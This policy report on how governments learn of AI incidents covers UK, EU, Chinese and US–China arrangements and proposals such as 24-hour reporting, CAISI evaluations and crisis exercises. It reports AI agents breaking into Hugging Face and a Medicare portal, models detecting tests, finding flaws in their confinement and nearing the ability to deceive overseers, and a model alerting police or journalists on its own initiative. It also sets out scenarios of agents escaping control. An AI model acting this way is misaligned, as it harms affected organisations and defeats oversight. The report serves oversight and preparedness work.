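On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again receive the most powerful models before release. He credited talks with the US government and the labs, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list all the models. It is therefore unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying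 on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Narayan also announced work on procedures for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He said that two government pilot projects had used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 software flaws, and that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a flaw from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs make early warnings more valuable, because attackers have less time to exploit a flaw after the government learns of it.

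### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to ask for information. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and any further information needed to show that it is complying. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation.

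The European Commission heard about two of the summer's incidents before it could fine anyone. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. If the official meant that disclosure, the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI's discovery, while Australia heard about the Medicare breach four weeks after OpenAI had documented it.

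The legal duty to report serious incidents may explain some of the difference. Both companies had also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines. But Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, so OpenAI would have had trouble keeping quiet anyway.

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

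One set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. A second set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

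It is somewhat unclear how binding these first requests were. Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information", and EU law often uses this term for questions a company may decline to answer. However, Mondaq applies that rule only to AI systems, meaning products built on models, and describes requests to model developers under Article 91 as requirements. The Act also provides for fines when a developer fails to comply with such a request, so the companies would have taken a serious risk by ignoring it.

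The Commission's power to request information did not quickly give it a full picture. In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes these questions from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur.

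The Commission could not have used these powers when Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos in April, because they did not yet apply. If Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 was accurate, the Commission did not have that version at its release either. An evaluation under Article 92 might give the Commission access to a model on the EU market, but it is less clear that the Act covers a model that a lab supplies only to partners in the United States. Uuk also describes an open letter from late November in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. This suggests the Commission had not yet evaluated any model under the Act.

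The EU's AI Office is also limited because it is a market regulator. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the officials who would respond to a foreign cyberattack mostly work for national governments. A lab's report may have to go through the AI Office before it reaches them, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules could restrict what the office passes on.

Virkkunen told reporters that labs' warnings about AI wiping out humanity might be marketing, but that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That rule is sensible for products, but it also gives a lab that wants to sell in Europe a reason to play down its model's dangers, and the Commission would need its own tests to detect this.

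### Countries without access or legal powers

A government with neither a testing agreement nor the power to demand information has to persuade the company or Washington to share it. The Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that such a government can't rely much on either. The order made no exception for allies, so Anthropic would have needed a US licence to supply the models to an allied country's finance ministry.

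After an incident, the affected country has more influence. Australia, for example, got OpenAI to send a senior executive to a parliamentary hearing. Its parliamentary committee proposed early access for the security agencies as a condition, but that matters only to a lab that wants to train models in Australia. A small country without cheap electricity or a large market has much less to bargain with.

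Governments could also pool their influence. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked the EU to support it. Such a board would still need information from labs or national agencies, and the governments with the most information might be the least willing to share it.

### China

Chinese regulators have reviewed generative AI services since August 2023. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), companies offering services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Chinese rules also require companies to report incidents.

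The assessments mainly address the wrong risks for a capability emergency. A company has to show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. A model could meet these requirements and still be dangerously good at hacking. Zhang and colleagues think the existing system could be extended to catastrophic risks, and the government has shown interest in such risks. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines divide AI incidents into four levels of severity.

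Officials can also visit labs in person. In a commentary published by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write that the Chinese government has sent officials to Chinese labs to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. They say the officials came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. The commentary doesn't give dates or name the labs. The discussions it describes fall far short of stationing officials in labs with access to the models and logs.

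Lee and Hedlin also point out that some Chinese agencies lack the technical skill to assess such models. Many of the best experts work at research institutes, which cannot force a company to give them access to its most advanced models or internal logs. So an official with the authority to demand test results may not know which ones to ask for.

The evidence for travel limits is somewhat better, but it also comes largely from unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities when they returned. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that the United States would detain them. The Journal described instructions to prominent people,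 not a general ban on travel by AI researchers.

These limits do more to keep information from foreigners than to inform Chinese officials. They may even leave officials less informed, because a researcher who expects questions about every foreign contact has a reason to make fewer contacts and may miss what others have discovered.

### The 48-hour rule and the Log4j flaw

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. If the flaw is in a component that someone else supplies, the company must also notify that supplier immediately. The rules, issued by the ministry and two other agencies, restrict publishing details before a fix is available and generally bar people from giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the product's supplier.

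The best-known case came less than three months later. On 24 November 2021 a security researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, a US nonprofit whose volunteers maintain the tool. Log4j is free, and programs use it to record their activity. An attacker could take control of a computer by getting a program on it to record a specially written line of text. So many programs used Log4j that the flaw put much of the internet at risk.

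Apache was the right organization to tell because its volunteers could write the fix, which they released in December. The flaw became widely known around 9 December. The ministry said it learned of the flaw that day from other cybersecurity organizations, 15 days after Apache did. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

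Whether Alibaba Cloud broke the rules is debatable. The 48-hour duty applies to suppliers of an affected product, and Log4j belonged to Apache. The rules only encourage others who find a flaw to report it. But Alibaba Cloud presumably used Log4j in its own services, which might have made it a supplier of affected products too. In any case, the rules allowed the company to tell Apache, and the ministry complained that it had not been told as well.

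The penalty was mild for a company of that size, but other companies could learn from it that the ministry wanted to be told early. A cautious company might now report a flaw to the ministry before telling the people who can fix it. In the Log4j case, such a delay would have left users worldwide exposed for longer.

An earlier report would have let the state tell power companies and banks to switch off the vulnerable feature while Apache worked on a repair. But the state could also have used the flaw to attack others. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new reporting rule. This is hard to prove, because governments rarely disclose how their hackers found a way in.

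An AI lab that discovers its agent in a hospital's network faces a similar choice of whom to call. The hospital can disconnect the affected machines, and the government can look for other victims. The lab can call both within the hour. The Log4j case supports requiring both calls, but it is a poor argument for making the hospital wait. It is less useful as a guide when a lab finds a dangerous ability in its own model, because there may be no outside victim or maintainer to warn.

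### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November.

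The announcement did not settle what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Several of the 2026 incidents would have met Triolo's threshold if they had affected Chinese systems, but few, if any, would have met Chan's.

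In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he again mentioned a direct channel for serious incidents, which he said the two sides had agreed to establish. The channel may therefore not have been operating yet, more than six weeks after the summit.

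Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi also called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, which is also Chinese state media.

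The next day Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no further detail from him about the incident channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither side can therefore point to an agreed text if the other breaks the understanding.

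Competition will limit what Washington and Beijing tell each other. If Washington warned Beijing about a new hacking ability, it would also reveal how far American models had advanced. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and after the meeting Bessent described some Chinese models as dangerous. Triolo thinks the channel could still be useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

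### What can a government pass on?

Suppose an AI agent from a US lab breaks into a water company's network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American computers, suspect the NSA, and use the new channel to ask. US officials may honestly reply that they know nothing about it, but that would do little to rule out an American source, because no federal law requires the lab to report the intrusion to them. To find out, the officials would have to call each lab, and the one responsible might not have noticed.

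Triolo therefore thinks both governments first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and Lee and Hedlin make the same argument. Without such a requirement, the governments can still use the channel to exchange questions and denials, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but an early warning is much less likely.

China's government would also have difficulty getting information, even though Chinese companies have reporting duties. Several leading Chinese labs publish their model weights, and as Lee and Hedlin note, the developer then has much less insight into how people use or modify the model. If someone used such a model to attack an American bank, the Chinese lab might have no logs to give its government.

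Under EU law, the European Commission could also know more than the US government about an American lab. The Commission could in principle warn US officials about an incident at the lab, but it would have to protect the company's confidential information.

Labs can also speak to many governments at once. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. Such a briefing reaches governments that have no testing institute and no influence over the labs. But China and Russia are permanent members of the Council, so the speakers could hardly describe an unreleased model's hacking methods there.

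OpenAI notified Australia directly, emailing Services Australia about the Medicare breach 13 days before Altman's briefing. Australia's prime minister made the breach public the day after the briefing. The Security Council can impose obligations on states, but the states would have to pass them on to the labs, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the attempt. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

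## Which proposed procedures would bring officials the facts in time?

Under some of the proposed procedures, a government could have learned of the Medicare breach three or four weeks sooner. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August 2026, so a deadline or a regular meeting might have led it to tell officials earlier. It is much less certain that any procedure would have shortened the almost eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach. It is also hard to estimate how much the procedures would have helped in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic briefed officials although no law required it to.

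### Deciding in advance what to report

The most detailed proposal comes from Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It would create a legal reporting duty modelled on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research:

1. Before releasing an advanced model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security.
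2. After the release, the developer treats any event that weakens a claim in this document as an incident.
3. It notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if the incident calls for one.
5. Once the danger has passed, the agency may investigate the cause, using the developer's documents and logs and the model itself.
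6. The agency can then require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. It could support this with a trial in which novices who used the model did no better than novices who didn't. If the developer later finds that the model is coaching someone through an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is false and the developer must report it.

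This helps because the lab does most of the thinking before an emergency. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. Ortega points out that the staff on call at a lab may not know whether an attack on a water plant meets this definition. But they can more easily compare the attack with a written claim.

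The definition also covers near-misses, which most current reporting duties do not. Nuclear regulators already require reports of near-misses. In 2024 a US plant had to report that its secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that a meltdown was coming.

In a short first notice, the developer would say what happened, what the effects were and what it had done so far. It could do this by phone or on a form sent to an inbox that officials watch around the clock. The developer may understand little after 24 hours, but Ortega thinks the agency may need to act before anyone fully understands the event. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is.

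A lab could reduce its reporting duties by claiming as little as possible. Ortega concedes this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims would bring back some of the vagueness that the scheme is meant to remove. Almost any misuse slightly weakens such a claim, and Ortega doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before a lab must report an event, so the agency might receive a great many reports or hardly any.

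Officials might also be unable to interpret what they receive. Ortega acknowledges that current tools cannot reliably show why a model produced a particular output, and leaves open whether an agency would have the skills to investigate. The proposed answer is to let investigators rerun the model with many different inputs until they find what caused the failure, which could work for a jailbreak but would work less well for an agent that behaves differently each time.

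The power to change every lab's procedures after one lab's failure is considerable. Ortega compares it to US regulators requiring reinforced cockpit doors after September 11. Ortega says that changes should be proportionate to the threat, but does not settle who would judge this. A right of appeal would partly address the concern.

### Tests before release and inside the lab

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The paper proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and give it more money, staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and say how it had responded.

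The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The blueprint also provides for periodic assessments by outside organizations that CAISI certifies. The assessors would examine how well a lab protects and monitors its models, which powerful models it uses internally, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. This could give earlier warning than a release test, since a model may be dangerous long before its release. CAISI would receive the findings, whereas outside auditors under the White House accord report to the company's board.

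The blueprint's proposal for reporting incidents is weaker. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", but the blueprint sets no deadline. Sixteen days after OpenAI published it, an agent running on one of the company's internal models broke into the Medicare portal. A regulator could argue that internal use counts as deployment, because the blueprint uses the phrase "internal deployments" elsewhere, but a lab could dispute this.

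One objection is that the plan favours OpenAI, because an overloaded agency could not delay the company's products and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI replies that a new institution should take on duties gradually, that no single body should be the gatekeeper, and that developers should remain liable for severe harm. That argument is fair for a centre as small as CAISI, but if the deadline passed, officials might have only the company's own account of the model, as they did with Mythos in the spring.

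CNAS proposes keeping information sharing voluntary for now while preparing to make it compulsory. Its report, CNAS (2025), describes two pressures on labs to share less. One is that a lab that discloses a problem can look more dangerous than rivals that keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, drew criticism for reporting that its Claude Opus 4 model, when prompted to take initiative, often tried to alert the police or journalists to serious misconduct by users. In later tests, several other leading models sometimes did the same. The other pressure is possible liability and regulation, which reportedly led lawyers to advise one developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

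CNAS therefore wants the White House science office and CAISI to draft a plan for mandatory sharing and testing, which the government would use if voluntary sharing broke down. The plan would identify the legal powers that already exist and any that Congress would have to add. This approach avoids burdening labs before there is evidence that mandatory measures are needed. But officials may not notice when a lab stops sharing information. They could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what would count as a breakdown, and four weeks of silence about a breach of a government website would be a reasonable example.

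### Putting weak signals together

An official who hears about one odd incident may not see that it belongs to a pattern. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Oman Observer, a former head of CISA proposes a weekly AI risks council to address this. Technical leaders from the labs would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials to review recent incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, along with intelligence about models from China and elsewhere. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is, and what to do now if it is true.

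The council would then write a classified assessment for a single senior White House official, covering the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in what the council knew, and steps to reduce the risk. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

The argument rests on cases such as the September 11 attacks, where the government had many of the relevant facts beforehand but nobody had put them together. Events in the summer of 2026 give it some support. In late June, the council could have compared OpenAI's German wiki case with the intrusions by Anthropic's and Google's models, if the labs had noticed and reported them.

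Labs on the council might not speak openly in front of their competitors, because they would have to admit their own failures to rivals and to officials who might punish them. The author points to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which rival companies shared sensitive information about threats, but those companies were cooperating against attackers they all faced. OpenAI's blueprint asks for legal certainty so that developers can exchange lessons from incidents, which suggests that lawyers may object too.

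A group that looks for the worst plausible scenario every week will also raise false alarms. The author accepts that many warnings do not justify drastic action, and the assessment would include the evidence against each scenario. Even so, officials who read alarming scenarios every week may stop taking them seriously.

Because the proposal needs no new agency or law, the White House could start quickly, but labs could also stop attending. The single official would have great influence over what the president heard. CNAS suggests a partial remedy in its own plan, under which the National Security Council and the White House science office would jointly lead a working group of agencies that reports regularly to Congress. The group is modeled on the government's Cyber Response Group, which meets both during and between crises. The Super Intelligence Force is the closest existing body to either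 proposal, but its reported meetings in the autumn of 2026 were weeks apart.

### The first 48 hours

Information is useful only if officials know what to do with it. Wasil and colleagues work out how officials might respond in three scenarios: AI research speeds up until the lab loses control of its model, a foreign government steals a model's weights, and users get past the safeguards of a freely downloadable model to develop biological weapons.

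In the first scenario, a lab's previous model had made its research two to three times as fast, and early estimates suggest a tenfold speedup from the new one. Tests also show that the new model can recognize when it is being tested and find flaws in the software that confines it, and that it is close to being able to reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. Officials might learn of these warning signs from interviews, test results, company reports or a whistleblower. They could also monitor public forums and watch for unusually fast purchases of AI hardware.

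The useful signs of theft come earlier, from intelligence work such as intercepting messages that show a foreign government knows about the model and plans to steal it.

When officials detect a sudden acceleration, the paper recommends that within 48 hours they do three things:

- halt further development of the dangerous system;
- secure its weights;
- bring together AI experts and national security experts.

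The president and senior advisers would decide on later steps. Wasil and colleagues speculate that the government would nationalize the most dangerous research and try to negotiate limits with China. They acknowledge that if China refused, the resulting race might leave scientists too little time to make the AI systems safe.

It is unclear what law would allow the halt. The export order of June 2026 cut off the users of two Anthropic models but did not forbid the company to train new models.

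A mistaken halt would also be expensive, and the estimate that triggers it could easily be wrong. The paper argues that a threat need only be plausible to deserve preparation, and that the government should set its triggers in advance. But nobody has agreed on the triggers. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, and OpenAI's blueprint says that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. A graded response would make mistakes less expensive. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts incidents into three severity classes and links each to specific scenarios, so that the response can be proportionate. Officials who doubted an estimate could then demand the data behind it before ordering a halt.

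Nationalization would put a very powerful technology under the president's control. Wasil and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they consider the opposite danger, that a lab's leaders might use an advanced system to overpower the government. Leaving such a system in private hands is not obviously safer. A plan that specified who could order a halt, for how long, and who would review the order would reduce the risk of abuse.

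Speed matters most for containment. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough against an AI system that has escaped human control, and that containment may fail if the system gains significant resources before anyone notices. They want developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures before an emergency. The government could not improvise these measures from outside.

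Wasil and colleagues suggest written plans, including flowcharts and a list of contacts at the labs, the companies that supply computing power and the security agencies. CNAS wants playbooks that show which legal powers fit each risk and who must decide, because an ordinary federal rule can take two or three years to make. Plans also go out of date. The government's National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016, went eight years without a substantive revision.

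The Australian prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A current list of contacts with the right phone number could have saved most of that time.

### Would officials have known sooner in 2026?

The table applies the proposals to the two cases. For the Medicare breach, it counts time from 12 August and compares the result with the date of OpenAI's email, 10 September.

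| Procedure | Mythos Preview | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly interviews with researchers (Wasil and colleagues) | Perhaps some weeks sooner, if a researcher mentioned its hacking skills | Up to four weeks sooner, if officials happened to interview someone who knew |
| Government auditors inside the lab (Wasil and colleagues) | Possibly as soon as the lab's own tests showed the skills | About four weeks sooner; more only if the auditors searched the logs themselves |
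| Notice within 24 hours (Ortega) | No sooner, since Anthropic did not release the model to the public | Not covered as written; about four weeks sooner if extended to internal models |
| CAISI evaluation and outside assessments (OpenAI) | The release test would not apply; a periodic assessment might have found the skills | Uncertain, because the model was internal and the blueprint sets no deadline |
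| Weekly council | Within about a week of Anthropic recognizing the skills, if it spoke up | About three weeks sooner, if OpenAI raised it at the next meeting |
| Mandatory sharing as a fallback (CNAS) | No sooner, unless the government had already activated the plan | Depends on the deadline in the plan |

In the Mythos case, how much extra time officials would have gained depends on when the briefings began, which is still unclear. If Anthropic briefed senior officials before its first partners got access, an interview or a council meeting would have gained them little time. If it briefed them only shortly before the announcement, they could have gained several weeks and warned the banks before release day.

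An auditor or an outside assessment would also have given officials evidence beyond Anthropic's own statements. In April, this may have helped them more than a few extra days.

If Ortega's scheme covered limited releases, it would have been useful for a different part of the Mythos story, the online group's unauthorized access to the model. If Anthropic's national security case had relied on keeping the model with vetted partners, that access would have weakened the case, and the company would have had to report the access within 24 hours of discovering it.

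In the Medicare case, the procedures would mostly have informed US officials, who would still have had to call the Australian government. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests that international organizations prepare crisis procedures they can activate without waiting for governments to agree. For example, a UN office could draw up a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders. For a single breached website, requiring the lab to call the victim would be faster.

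Earlier detection would take more than interviews, because an interviewer cannot ask about an event that nobody at the lab has noticed. OpenAI found the breach only by searching its old runs. Assessors who checked how well the lab monitored its agents might have led it to look sooner. The assessments of internal monitoring are therefore perhaps the most valuable part of OpenAI's blueprint, even though the blueprint's incident rule is weak.

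### Rehearsing a crisis

Some of these procedures could fail for reasons that a written plan doesn't show. RAND, a US research organization, has used an exercise to test how officials might respond to an attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each group played senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

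In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

About 50 people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The report does not list lab employees as a separate group of players.

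The players' choices depended above all on who they thought had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, such as around Taiwan, but if an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They considered these responses incompatible, so a wrong guess in the first week could have made the right response much harder.

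They also wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work in private companies, so the government might need to partner with the labs. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

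These findings strengthen the case for labs notifying officials quickly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents were responsible. In a more destructive attack, a call from the lab might stop officials from blaming a foreign government.

But the exercise could not show whether such a call would come. The organizers supplied the answer in the second half, so no player had to get it from a company whose lawyers were urging silence. Players who know nobody will die may also take more or fewer risks than they would in office. The report doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is. Smith and colleagues present the results as a list of issues and needs, and leave judging which policy is best to later work with more runs of the exercise.

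An exercise with real lab staff could test the reporting procedures more directly. Organizers might give a lab's security team an ambiguous log on a Friday evening and measure how long a senior official took to hear about it. CNAS recommends regular exercises with government, companies and nonprofits, and Somani and colleagues want developers to practise their own procedures for raising an alarm.

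Real incidents can also show where a procedure failed, if someone independent examines them. An article in Lawfare proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members from government, industry and civil society, which would begin by examining cyberattacks involving AI. The board would work too slowly to help during an emergency, but it could try to establish when a lab's staff first knew about an incident. Outsiders still cannot say with confidence when OpenAI's staff first knew about the incident involving the German wiki.
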